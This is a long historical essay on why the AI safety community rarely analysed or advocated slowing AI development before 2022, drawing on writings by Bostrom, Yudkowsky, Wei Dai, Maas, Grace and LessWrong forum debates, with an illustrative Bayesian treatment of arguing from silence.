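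By 2014 Bostrom, the community's best-known philosopher, had published an argument that slowing part of AI's development might be good, along with reasons to doubt that it was practical. He did not follow it with a campaign or suggest that others start one. A commentary in *Superintelligence 28*, a guide to the book for an online reading group, challenged his picture of the competition, pointing out that firms were already racing and that it was unclear how well the simple model matched real competition. It also noted that many of his proposals for collaboration assumed AI would be fairly easy to improve. A very secretive international project, for instance, makes less sense if progress is long and gradual.

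A LessWrong commenter, apparently in the same reading group, thought people were neglecting policy. The commenter argued that regulation might be hard, but that its difficulty should be compared with that of building some safe kind of AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. The argument that Grace later made famous had thus already appeared in a comment on someone else's post.

### Forum arguments and Yudkowsky's essays, 2016–2017

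In 2016 a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why people who feared AI did so little to slow it down. Together, the short replies cover most of the reasons people still gave in 2022. One commenter had heard that any attempt would antagonise most AI researchers and delay AI very little, so it was better to befriend them and persuade them to take safety seriously.

A second commenter agreed and went further, arguing that anyone trying to slow AI research would want to keep it secret and so would not write about it on a public forum. The reason given was that AI researchers were far more powerful than the people worried about safety and might turn against them. The commenter compared this with living under a totalitarian regime, where people who want to overthrow the government learn not to mention it. The comment is a public description, from the time, of self-censorship and the motive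 for it. However, it is only one person's account of why others were quiet, and the comparison with a totalitarian regime was plainly exaggerated.

Another participant objected to that comparison as needlessly offensive and argued that slowing AI might not make it safer. Slower progress would prolong exposure to state risks and leave more computing power available when powerful AI arrived, which could make its arrival more disruptive. If slowing AI had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of the benefit if it were certain to help. AI research was also far larger than safety research, so the same money would change safety research much more. The participant concluded that safety work was at least hundreds of times more effective than slowing AI, and that it would be foolish to endanger that work by alienating AI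 researchers.

In response to this argument, one participant suggested that the size of AI research might favour slowing it. If the same effort could increase safety research tenfold or cut general AI research by 1 per cent, it would either add $9 million to a $1 million field or remove $100 million from a $10 billion one. The reply was that research has diminishing returns because people solve the easier problems first, so adding a dollar to a small field helps it more than removing a dollar hurts a large one. Somebody else noted that this assumes a particular pattern of discovery, and that in some fields returns rise once researchers pass a threshold.

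This exchange has much of what we would expect from considered judgment, including specific objections, a rough calculation and a willingness to answer the other side. But the calculation used made-up odds, and nobody offered evidence that AI researchers would react as badly as the commenters expected.

By 2017 people were applying similar reasoning to policy in general. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, listed reasons for not trying to influence AI policy yet. One was that working on AI safety then was like working on climate change in 1900, because nearly all the harms lay in the future. But better coordination among the main developers and regulation of autonomous weapons seemed achievable to him, and he thought setting up institutions early could be useful later. None of this was about slowing AI specifically, but anyone who thought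 it too early for any outreach would also have thought it too early to campaign for a slowdown.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, is partly about why groups stay quiet. He described an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets everyone leave without embarrassment but that nothing would do the same for AGI, so people should not wait for alarm about it to become respectable.

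Yudkowsky therefore described in the essay something very like pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers and the wider public, more than four years before Grace suspected it among her own colleagues. But he wanted people to start working on alignment and did not ask them to slow AI down.

The following month he wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* for colleagues at MIRI. It set out what a project would need to build AGI without disaster: trustworthy leadership, closed research, strong security, a commitment to the common good, staff who took alignment seriously, and enough resources. He thought existing projects fell well short. Closed research would slow competitors by denying them ideas, but the document was about how a leading project should behave and did not propose slowing the whole field. MIRI did not publish it until May 2022, so people outside the institute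 could not have learned from it before then how dangerous he thought existing projects were.

### Coordination without a plan, 2019–2020

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one system safe, from global solutions, which ensure that nobody anywhere builds an unsafe one. It describes four broad ways to protect the whole world: enforcing a comprehensive ban on AI, letting the first superintelligence prevent others, having many AI systems police each other, and merging people with AI. According to its abstract, people had proposed far fewer global solutions than local ones. A researcher in 2019 could thus notice this gap and publish on it in an academic journal.

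The same year, Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked who was thinking directly about global coordination on AI safety and where they were discussing it. He wrote that many technical researchers no longer expected a complete solution and hoped that partial ones would buy time for coordination. He knew of one Oxford centre that worked on the subject, but he didn't know of a forum where he could ask his questions.

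A source told him that a fair amount of discussion was happening in private. Some of it stayed private because people worried about information hazards, and about the unilateralist's curse when deciding whether to release such information. One person who answered his question agreed that both worries weighed heavily on the field and thought them legitimate. This is direct evidence, from the middle of the period, that people used the reasoning in Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's paper to justify keeping strategy out of public view.

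Dai later gained access to a small sample of these private documents, which he thought fairly representative, and they worried him. The governance researchers seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in safety would produce an AI that was both safe and competitive, so that the remaining problem was to stop developers from neglecting safety to get ahead. Technical researchers increasingly suspected that no feasible amount of safety work would be enough, in which case the world would need to stop, limit or slow AI at some point. Each group relied on an assumption that the other had begun to doubt or had not heard questioned.

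One person replied that this matched his or her impression of most governance researchers. Another disagreed mainly about the odds, putting the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10 per cent and the chance of extreme global cooperation at about 5 per cent. That person wanted more work on cooperation of that kind but was happy for many governance researchers to pursue milder policies, which were likelier to succeed and would build their credibility. Dai also knew of someone who had left a safety organisation partly because its approach seemed too difficult, and of someone else who privately had little idea how his or her own research would lead to safe AI but had not, as far as he knew, written so publicly. (Dai would later go looking for early calls for a pause.)

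In his widely read book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, briefly considered a ban on general-purpose AI. He objected that a ban would mean giving up enormous benefits, and he doubted that anyone could enforce it, because researchers make much of their progress with ideas on whiteboards and nobody knows in advance which ideas to forbid. Yet he rejected the claim that society can never control research, citing biologists' restraint over altering genes that people pass on to their children. His main proposal was to redesign AI so that machines would be uncertain about what people want and would defer to them. He did not examine milder ways of slowing AI, such as limits on funding or computing power, at comparable length.

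Ord discussed dangerous technologies more generally in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought that preventing the development of a risky technology might often be too difficult, and recommended speeding up protective technologies instead. He also thought that abandoning technological progress altogether would be a mistake, because humanity would lose most of what it could achieve. For AI, he recommended alignment research, international collaboration on safety and work on governance. He put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next century at about one in ten, but he gave very little space to slowing AI down.

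### An anonymous question in 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited participants in an online chat, and MIRI published an edited transcript in November. The other participants were anonymous by default, and he asked them to say what they actually thought rather than guess at his views. Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about alignment, and when asked whether the difficulty was technical or social, he said it was technical. He said that even several projects working together, or several major governments, could not stop someone else from building AGI between three months and two years later unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

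The participant objected that this sounded like a very large coordination problem. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computing industry, but that Earth would never do the same. He thought that at any realistic level of coordination, the problem was essentially technical.

Someone then asked whether it was hopeless to create so much public fear that every AI project became difficult. Yudkowsky replied that this might delay AI by three months and lose a great deal of goodwill, or perhaps delay it by two years, but "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He added that frightened voters might demand a government project, which he expected to be worse than DeepMind. When a participant suggested that public opposition had delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months, he answered that the opposition had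 also driven the science abroad and blocked its good uses. He thought that fear was powerful but that nobody could steer it, and that officials might use it to argue that their country must build AGI first.

He insisted that he was not dismissing the whole strategy, but he thought it lacked any account of how the delay would end in survival. He also asked anyone thinking of trying to slow a competitor to talk to him at length first, because such attempts could easily backfire. Someone worried about the unilateralist's curse would be expected to make that request, but coming from a person of his standing, it could also discourage people.

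Yudkowsky opposed a public campaign, but he wanted secrecy to slow AI progress. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers used up whenever they published for status and salaries, and he wanted companies to reward people who kept results secret. In a preface to the transcript, he added that it would be better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

### How much of this was analysis

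Eight of these texts take positions on slowing, halting or banning a technology that are clear enough to compare. In the table below, "stated" means the writer named the condition, and "implied" means the condition follows from the reason the writer gave.

| Text | Attention to slowing | What would change the position |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A few sentences, based on several pages about strategy | AI that does not improve in sharp jumps (stated) |
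| Gwern, from about 2012 | Most of a long essay, on whether it can be done | Moore's law surviving a serious attempt to stop it (stated) |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013–14 | Part of a 60-page survey | A precedent for giving up a general-purpose technology (implied) |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Much of a chapter | The balance between risks of waiting and risks of the transition (stated) |
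| Effective Altruism Forum reply, 2016 | Two short arguments | Better than 60 to 40 odds that slower is safer, and a cheap way to slow AI (implied) |
| Russell's *Human Compatible*, 2019 | A short passage | A way to tell in advance which research to forbid (implied) |
| Ord's *The Precipice*, 2020 | A short passage | Evidence that people can block a risky technology (implied) |
| Yudkowsky's chat, 2021 | A few exchanges | A plan that leads from delay to survival (stated) |

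Only Gwern, Sotala and Yampolskiy, and Bostrom examined slowing AI at any length, all before 2015. Gwern focused on chips and brain emulation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy reached their firmest conclusions about permanent relinquishment. Bostrom came closest to asking whether slower progress towards superintelligence would be good. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* is the main later exception, though it considers a ban alongside many other options. Russell and Ord gave reasons in their books, but so briefly that they came closer to dismissing the idea in passing.

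The reasons overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky, Sotala and Yampolskiy, Russell and Ord all thought slowing AI would require too many people to cooperate. Bostrom and the 2016 commenter were unsure whether delay would reduce risk overall. The commenter and Yudkowsky also feared losing the goodwill of people who built AI. Tomasik worried that publicity would speed up a race, and Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that governments would start one.

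However, these writers did not reach their conclusions independently. Bostrom co-edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter, Shulman worked at Yudkowsky's institute and wrote a paper with Bostrom, and Sotala had also been a researcher at the institute. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate inquiries would have been. A newcomer in 2019 could have read the same conclusion in several books and essays and assumed that several people had tested it independently, when a small circle had done most of the testing some years earlier.

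The arguments about slowing AI also changed less than AI itself did between 2014 and 2021. In those years neural networks came to dominate the field, and companies began training much larger models on specialised chips. Gwern had expected that AI designed from scratch might need comparatively little hardware, so this shift made his point about concentrated chip production more relevant to it. Neither Russell's discussion of a ban nor Yudkowsky's answers in 2021 addressed slowing AI by restricting its supply of chips.

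## What the missing analysis does and does not show

By 2014 Bostrom, Gwern, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had all examined ways of slowing technology, but hardly anyone in AI safety built on their work over the next seven years. Wei Dai, who had read some of the field's private strategy documents in 2019, later pointed out the gap in a LessWrong discussion. He wrote that for roughly its first 20 years the field was "almost fully united" behind trying to build a safe superintelligence, with no attempt to coordinate a pause. In his account this lasted until 2022, when Yudkowsky published his essay on "Death with Dignity". Dai found the lack of disagreement remarkable, and equally remarkable that nobody seemed to have noticed it or asked why.

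The discussion dates from 2025 or 2026, since one participant linked to their own review from January 2025. Dai was therefore writing at least two years after Grace's essay on slowing AI. He was wrong that nobody had noticed, because Alexander and Grace had both asked in 2022 why so few people tried to slow AI, and the participant's review had made a similar observation. His claim that nobody had investigated is stronger, because these writers relied mostly on their own impressions.

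In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai called it "a clear mistake" that early safety researchers paid so little attention to the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause. He partly blamed Yudkowsky, whose original plan was to race to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and whose followers inherited the plan. Dai is not a neutral observer, since he says he argued against the plan from the beginning and is therefore also claiming to have been right.

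### Looking for exceptions

Apart from his own posts, the closest thing to early support for a pause that Dai could find was Tomasik's 2013 essay on international cooperation. But Tomasik suspected that research like MIRI's would do more good, and he recommended cooperation mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. Dai had run several searches with AI tools but did not fully trust the results, because he was unsure which keywords to use and some old material might no longer be searchable. He asked whether anyone remembered anything else.

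Other participants had little to add. One pointed to the anonymous person who questioned Yudkowsky in the 2021 chat, but acknowledged that this person was only asking questions. Another thought *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* was the first sign that MIRI favoured a pause, which is a generous reading because the memo is about how a single project should behave.

Dai was looking for people who supported a pause, but there would also have been few of them if the field had carefully considered the idea and rejected it. Their absence therefore does little to show whether there was a taboo. A lack of careful arguments on either side would be stronger evidence of one. Bostrom weighed the question in his chapter, as did Sotala and Yampolskiy in their survey, though neither work would count as an exception to Dai's claim. After 2014, even opponents of slowing AI published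 little such analysis.

### Premises that left no room for a pause

One participant thought a few shared assumptions could explain the gap without any taboo. People had not expected computing power to be a bottleneck. Most current proposals for stopping dangerous AI would restrict the supply of powerful chips, which come from few factories and are fairly easy to track. If a small group could build AGI on ordinary computers, a worldwide agreement would have to be far more intrusive. Another participant recalled that Yudkowsky had imagined thousands of possible AGI projects, and compared the problem to the drug trade. If building AGI were as easy as running a cartel, nobody could prevent it, and the best option would be to make sure someone responsible built it first.

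People had also expected AI to improve very suddenly. A pause is easiest to imagine if, for several years, the public can talk to impressive AI systems but superintelligence does not yet exist. The participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had hardly allowed for such a period in his essay on fire alarms. Yudkowsky had expected people to believe AGI was close only when a machine seemed intelligent in conversation, by which time the machine would already be an AGI.

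The participant also suggested that people had regarded publicity as an information hazard. An international campaign for a pause would have drawn attention to a small field whose members feared that their ideas could help someone build AGI. The participant considered this a weaker reason than the others. Someone else defended it, saying that earlier publicity about AI risk had led people to do foolish things such as founding OpenAI.

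Two of these premises appear in texts from the time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that AI might improve in sharp jumps, and Gwern thought that an AI designed from scratch might need much less hardware than a copied brain. It is harder to show that the premises influenced people in the way the participant suspected. The participant did not think people had consciously reasoned from them, but suspected that they acted as "hidden steering vectors" that kept anyone from thinking of a pause as an option. If so, most people were not afraid to discuss slowing AI, but had not examined the idea either.

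Dai replied that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who was prominent on LessWrong, had not shared these assumptions. Dai added that more and more safety researchers, including people at DeepMind and OpenAI, came to hold similar views to Christiano's as neural networks succeeded during the 2010s. Yet no significant support for a pause appeared until 2022.

This is a good objection to the claim that the premises explain everyone's silence. It leaves open why Christiano and those who agreed with him said so little. Someone who expected gradual progress could have decided to wait, reasoning that there would be time to slow down once the danger was easier to see. But that would have been a reason to start preparing for a pause, and a researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind also had an employer to consider.

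Another participant asked what coordinating a pause could even have meant before companies were racing. Dai mostly described preparation. The community could have admitted that alignment research might fail, discussed politics and social movements, studied the obstacles to a pause, and persuaded prominent AI researchers to warn the public sooner. It could have raised money and built institutions for the purpose. It might then have sought an early ban, backed an international project that excluded all others, or waited for a race to begin and opposed it from a stronger position.

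The participant answered that some of this had happened. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had discussed the possible failure of alignment and a single international project as a strategy, and the Future of Life Institute had recruited well-known researchers such as Russell. The participant also thought that an early ban made no sense and that a pause became a coherent demand only once there was an arms race to oppose. This may excuse silence in 2010, but it is a weaker excuse for silence in 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind were both trying to build AGI and Yudkowsky was telling his colleagues that no existing project was adequate.

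Replies to Dai's other posts suggest that some people in the field had considered stopping, though he describes a field that never had. One person reported believing since the early 1990s that a pause long enough to be useful was unachievable, and thought plenty of others had believed the same. Another observed that MIRI's strategy had long included using a limited AI to enforce a lasting ban on all other dangerous AI. On that account, some people had accepted that the world needed to stop, but expected an AI to enforce the stop because they didn't believe governments could. These are recollections from years or decades later, by people defending a position in an argument.

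### When silence counts as evidence

Arguing from silence means inferring that something did not happen because no record of it survives. The inference is sound when the event would very probably have left a record and someone would probably have found it by now. If nobody has reported a fire in a busy street, there was probably no fire, but the lack of a report is almost no evidence against a conversation having taken place in a private office.

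The same test applies to the AI safety community. Suppose that a group which had seriously considered slowing AI would leave a thorough public analysis 60 per cent of the time, and that a group with a taboo would leave one 10 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of finding no analysis is then 40 per cent under considered judgment and 90 per cent under a taboo. The absence favours a taboo by

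0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 to 1.

If the two explanations are treated as equally likely at the start, the chance of a taboo is now about 69 per cent, which is a real increase but far from proof.

The result depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure, which may seem low for a community of this size. If nine people each had an independent 10 per cent chance of writing such an analysis, at least one would do so about 61 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. But the chances were not independent in this community, because its members read the same essays, worked for a handful of organisations and worried about the same information hazards. Whatever kept one of them from publishing probably kept others from doing so.

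If the group did most of its reasoning in private, the 60 per cent might fall to 20. The ratio would then be 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. The silence would be almost no evidence of a taboo, and the same reader would put the chance of one at only 53 per cent.

An incomplete search weakens the argument as well. Let p be the chance that considered judgment leaves a public analysis, q the chance that a taboo does, and s the chance that a search finds an analysis if one exists. Coming back empty-handed favours a taboo by

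(1 − qs) / (1 − ps).

If Dai's searches had an even chance of finding such a text, the ratio would fall from 2.25 to 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. Even if the searches were certain to find any such text (s = 1), a group that rarely published its reasoning (a low p) would look much like one that had done no reasoning.

The calculation also assumes that there was no analysis to find, which depends on what counts as one. If Bostrom's chapter counts, finding it favours considered judgment by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6 to 1, and by 2 to 1 even if the group published only 20 per cent of the time. Bostrom had thought carefully about speed, but he did not examine whether people should campaign to slow AI. What counts as an analysis therefore matters more than the exact percentages. It seems fairest to say that the community had published an analysis of whether slower AI would be safer, but almost none of whether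 anyone should ask for it.

The lack of an analysis is even less help in telling a taboo from shared premises, because people rarely write long papers about options they have never considered. If a group that took the impossibility of a pause for granted would produce an analysis 15 per cent of the time, and a group with a taboo would produce one 10 per cent of the time, the absence of an analysis favours a taboo by only 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06 to 1.

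### How much stayed private

Some reasoning about strategy did stay private, including the documents Dai read and, until 2022, *Six Dimensions*. The best-documented policy of this kind came in November 2018, when MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed the following May that the policy applied to the institute's research overall.

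MIRI had several reasons for keeping its research private. It was trying to become less confused about basic concepts such as optimisation, and it feared that a deep insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Its example was probability theory, which cannot recognise a picture of a cat but was central to discovering the methods that can. Nobody could predict which insights would have this effect, so MIRI thought long delays before publication might be wise. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they did not first have to judge whether each idea was safe. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time that MIRI wanted for research.

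MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have serious drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit researchers, collaborate with outsiders, get useful criticism and raise money. MIRI said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. It had evidently thought about them, so the decision is a good example of considered judgment about what to publish.

The policy is much weaker evidence that MIRI had private arguments about slowing AI, because it covered research results and came too late to explain why so little appeared between 2015 and 2018. Two other remarks in the update are more relevant. MIRI said that it was not trying to influence the wider field, because plenty of others were already doing outreach and it considered itself better suited to research. It also said that explaining its thinking to outsiders was no longer a priority. Both remarks make silence about strategy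 more likely, whatever MIRI's staff thought of slowing AI.

Yet the update itself used thousands of words to publicly justify a strategic choice, the institute's secrecy. The institute could also have included a few paragraphs on why it was not asking anyone to slow down, and these need not have revealed any technical idea. It came closest in a footnote, where the writer said it would be a tragedy if humanity never built AGI, comparable on an astronomical scale to AGI killing everyone. That is a reason to reject a permanent ban, but it has little bearing on a delay of ten or twenty years, which would make almost no difference on the same scale.

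This evidence justifies lowering the 60 per cent, though perhaps not all the way to 20. People did keep strategic documents private, some of them out of concern about information hazards. But nobody has shown that those documents contained a careful case against slowing AI, and the ones Dai read left him worried.

### What appeared once people looked

Once people began to study the subject, they quickly produced a good deal of work. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index of posts on the topic, includes lc's essay of 5 April 2022, Grace's of 22 December 2022 and a reading list by Zach Stein-Perlman from 17 April 2023. On 9 August 2022, Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance, published *Paths Untaken* on Verfassungsblog, for a series about law and the long-term future. The essay covers the history of technologies that people chose not to build.

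In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (Maas, 2022), his version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Maas observed that proposals to contain or avert advanced AI had not received much attention. He thought this was often because people assumed that military and economic competition made restraint hopeless, or that anyone who held back would leave the field to less scrupulous developers. Eleven people, several of whom worked on AI governance, had given him comments. Maas was well placed to have heard of a thorough private literature on slowing AI, if one existed.

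Maas then questioned the assumption by collecting cases. States had started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. He later described a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed proper investigation.

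Maas wanted restraint studied as a backup plan, but he did not conclude that anyone should slow AI. He thought restraint had been easier for technologies with a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, or a hostile public, and that AI had these features weakly or not at all. His essay shows that someone could examine restraint in public without campaigning for it. He needed no new fact about AI to do so, and most of his historical material was already available in 2015.

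He also warned about missing records, and the warning applies equally to Dai's thread. Historians remember weapons that states built and treaties that failed, while a project cancelled at the planning stage may survive only as an obscure footnote. People therefore underestimate how often restraint has happened, and they tend to assume that any cancelled project they do find would never have worked. A strategy that a few researchers considered over dinner in 2016 and then dropped would leave even less of a record.

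Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, took a more detailed approach in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looked for cases in which someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, yet climate scientists and activists had effectively prevented even research on it. Safety rules had made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. The first challenge trial for a covid vaccine came only after several vaccines had already been approved.

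AI Impacts concluded that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Its main doubt was whether any single company or government could have captured the benefits. If none could, nobody had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. It also pointed out that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

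The history of geoengineering is also a rare example of a research taboo ending. AI Impacts reported that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. The burst of writing about slowing AI in 2022 and 2023 looks similar on a much smaller scale, but a few people in one circle produced much of it. Grace worked at AI Impacts, which also supported Stein-Perlman's series *Slowing AI*, and Stein-Perlman thanked her for discussions. Their speed shows that the analysis took little effort, but not that fear had been the obstacle, because people who had simply taken a premise for granted would also have made quick progress once someone questioned it.

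The reading list *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) is the best inventory of what specialists knew about. Stein-Perlman found little research on whether or how to slow AI, and wrote that there were no experts on the subject. Of the ten entries in the list's main section, seven were published in 2022 or 2023, and the other three are unpublished texts or drafts by Lukas Gloor, Michael Aird and Maas. Older work appears further down, but it mostly deals with races, standards and cooperation between developers.

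The list also shows how easily a search can miss relevant work. It omits Gwern's essay on chip factories, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, three of the fullest early discussions. Stein-Perlman may have thought them too old or too indirect, and he invited additions. He also suspected a small bias, because people who bother to write about slowing AI tend to be optimistic about it. Someone who considered the idea in 2016 and rejected it would have had less reason to write up the analysis, which is another argument for lowering the 60 per cent.

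Stein-Perlman wrote "Probably private docs" under two headings, one of them on ways for developers to coordinate. Elsewhere he listed a private 2021 literature review on auditing and certification, and private collections of policy ideas. These entries confirm that some relevant work was private. But after 2022, when slowing AI had become an ordinary subject on LessWrong, anyone with an old memo explaining why the community should not attempt it had a good reason to publish the memo, or at least to tell Stein-Perlman about it. The only private item he dated before 2022 was the auditing review.

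## Participants' accounts of why they kept quiet

In April 2022 the LessWrong user lc asked why people who expected AI to kill everyone were not trying to talk DeepMind's researchers out of building it. lc had learned "informally" that such thinking was close to taboo. Many people replied, and several described what they had thought, said or avoided saying over the previous few years. Their replies provide much of the useful first-hand testimony about the silence, because they wrote before slowing AI became an ordinary subject. Alexander and Grace gave longer explanations later that year. In 2023 two campaigners accused the community of lying.

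### The argument over the word "taboo"

lc compared the problem with Iran's nuclear programme as Israel sees it. Israel builds missile defences but doubts they would be enough, so it also tries to delay Iran with sanctions and sabotage and by persuading nuclear scientists to defect. An Israeli strategist would not accept that delay is pointless because Iran will get the bomb eventually. Iran might never get it, and even if it does, people will have gone on living in the meantime. lc thought that anyone who considered AGI a worse danger than an Iranian bomb, and had little hope for alignment, should reason the same way.

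lc mainly wanted nonviolent resistance and organised outreach to researchers, a narrower proposal than advocating a slowdown in general. lc had already tried outreach with EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that openly released large language models and whose members mostly accepted the arguments about AI risk. In the group's chat channel on alignment, lc told members that they seemed to be hastening everyone's death, then argued politely with a few of them for about an hour. Some conceded that one of their technical posts had been a mistake, and some also admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work, however dangerous. lc did not know whether the conversation had done any lasting good, but suspected that it had.

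One commenter denied that slowing AI was a taboo subject, saying they had been discussing whether to do something like it "off and on for the past five years" and that people took such ideas seriously even when they disagreed. If so, these conversations went back to about 2017 and left very little public record.

Another commenter did feel a taboo, an inhibition they found hard to put into words. They compared thinking about the subject to wanting to ask a stranger a silly question without an excuse, and to the moment early in the covid pandemic when a shop assistant asked why they were buying so many tins. They guessed that the feeling was the echo of "a social flinch".

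These two people may both have been describing the community accurately. Someone with the right friends could have argued about slowing AI for years, while someone who knew only the forums got the impression that they shouldn't mention it. Another commenter had always thought the idea obvious, had wondered why it was discussed so little, and was surprised that anyone felt inhibited. On reflection, this person felt no inhibition about brainstorming but some about acting, because a clumsy attempt could make it harder for everyone else to coordinate. That distinction fits Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's principle of conformity, which restrains people from acting alone but gives them no reason to stop thinking. The flinch that the other commenter described is harder to defend, because it began before there was any plan to restrain.

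lc soon gave way on the word, writing "Shouldn't have used that word", but still reported "a lot of weird resistance" to the idea. The post now has "quasi-taboo" where one of the replies quotes it as saying "taboo", so lc seems to have softened it after the exchange. Someone else had also found "taboo" a bit strong but had understood immediately what lc meant. And lc's own post offered a more ordinary explanation for the silence, which was that people thought such strategies infeasible or too risky.

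One participant blamed an unwritten rule in effective altruism against making enemies of powerful groups, and said people enforced it strongly but never acknowledged it. The participant's example was the top comment on lc's post. The comment warned that a researcher who felt attacked would dismiss better arguments later, and said it was wiser to treat researchers as future allies. This is a poor example of a taboo, because the comment made a reasoned prediction where anyone could dispute it. The participant's other example was an unverified story about an organisation keeping people out of a documentary because they had spoken disrespectfully about governments' handling of covid.

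Most replies discussed whether lc's idea would work. One person pointed out that outreach would tend to remove the people who worried most, and that if DeepMind's more careful researchers left, Meta's might build AGI instead. Others wanted to help, and somebody circulated a spreadsheet for volunteers. A few people reacted differently. One commenter thought lc had independently reached some of the conclusions of the Unabomber, an American terrorist who mailed bombs to scientists and others. Another asked readers not to physically harm AI researchers. lc had asked only for nonviolent methods, but an analogy with Israel, which people have accused of killing enemy scientists, made the request easy to misread.

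On the whole, people responded as they would to a proposal they were willing to consider. Their responses are weaker evidence about 2018, because anyone who found the subject improper could have stayed out of the discussion, and because Yudkowsky, the community's most famous pessimist, had said only days earlier in his "Death with Dignity" essay that alignment would probably fail.

The post eventually reached nearly 650 karma, the score LessWrong calculates from readers' votes. Seeing how many people agreed with it, one reader began to doubt whether the consensus against such ideas had ever been real. Perhaps it had been a "signaling equilibrium", in which each person shows agreement because everybody else does. The reader was in effect suspecting pluralistic ignorance after seeing evidence of what other members thought, much as the Princeton students did. But people who like a post are more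 likely to vote on it, and votes don't show whether voters already agreed or were persuaded by the post.

### Why one person argued against bans, and stopped

The commenter who denied the taboo supported lc's proposal after years of arguing against it. In an explanation apparently written by the same person, the old argument began with how hard governments find it to limit fossil fuels, even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm. The commenter thought AI was in the position fossil fuels would be in if climatology did not exist and the only recognised experts on the long-term effects of burning oil were the engineers and executives of oil companies.

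One remedy would have been to create a separate field of experts on AI risk. The commenter thought convincing people inside the industry would be even better, which would leave AI safety in a stronger position than climate policy rather than a weaker one. That required not antagonising them, so the commenter advised against calling for bans, "at least not yet".

This person had changed their mind for two reasons. They now gave AGI even odds of arriving by around 2030 rather than around 2040, which cut the time left from about eighteen years to about eight. They also no longer relied on their assumption that alarming demonstrations would alert people and make a ban easier as AGI came closer.

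This is the best testimony for the considered-judgment interpretation. The commenter had a specific argument, attached a condition to it, and changed position when beliefs relevant to it changed. They wrote the explanation in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT made the danger easier to discuss. By then they thought their old position was wrong, so they were not defending it. But the testimony is one person's memory of private conversations, and the argument depends on a guess about how the industry would react to a call for a ban. The Effective Altruism Forum commenters of 2016 had made the same guess, also without evidence.

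At least one person applied the unilateralist's curse to slowing AI. Even after changing sides, the commenter cited it as the reason for wanting a well-coordinated group, not "lone wolves", to do the work after a lot of planning.

Another commenter suggested that people who worked on AI governance had a different reason to avoid protest. Groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER hoped to become the experts governments would consult in an emergency. Governments may accept drastic advice then, as many did when they imposed covid lockdowns, but officials might not trust an adviser who had spent the previous years causing trouble with a grassroots campaign. The commenter was not sure that anyone had really reasoned this way. Anyone who had would probably have kept quiet about it, because officials who learned of a plan to seem moderate until an emergency would be less likely to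 trust the people behind it.

### Friends in the companies

Alexander's August 2022 essay, in the version released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), addressed the social side by considering what it would mean to be a little hostile to AI companies. One might "glare a little" at a friend who took a job advancing AI, instead of getting excited about the friend's new project, or one might agitate for regulation. Supporting regulation would not require much faith in regulators, because burdensome rules could hold an industry back whether or not they were wise. He thought the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped both industries. He ruled out anything violent or illegal because it would be the quickest way to lose all support.

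Alexander proposed glaring at friends over their jobs, and he presented this as a departure from how people behaved. Glaring is a very mild sanction, so his proposal suggests that even slight disapproval of a friend's job was outside the norms of the time.

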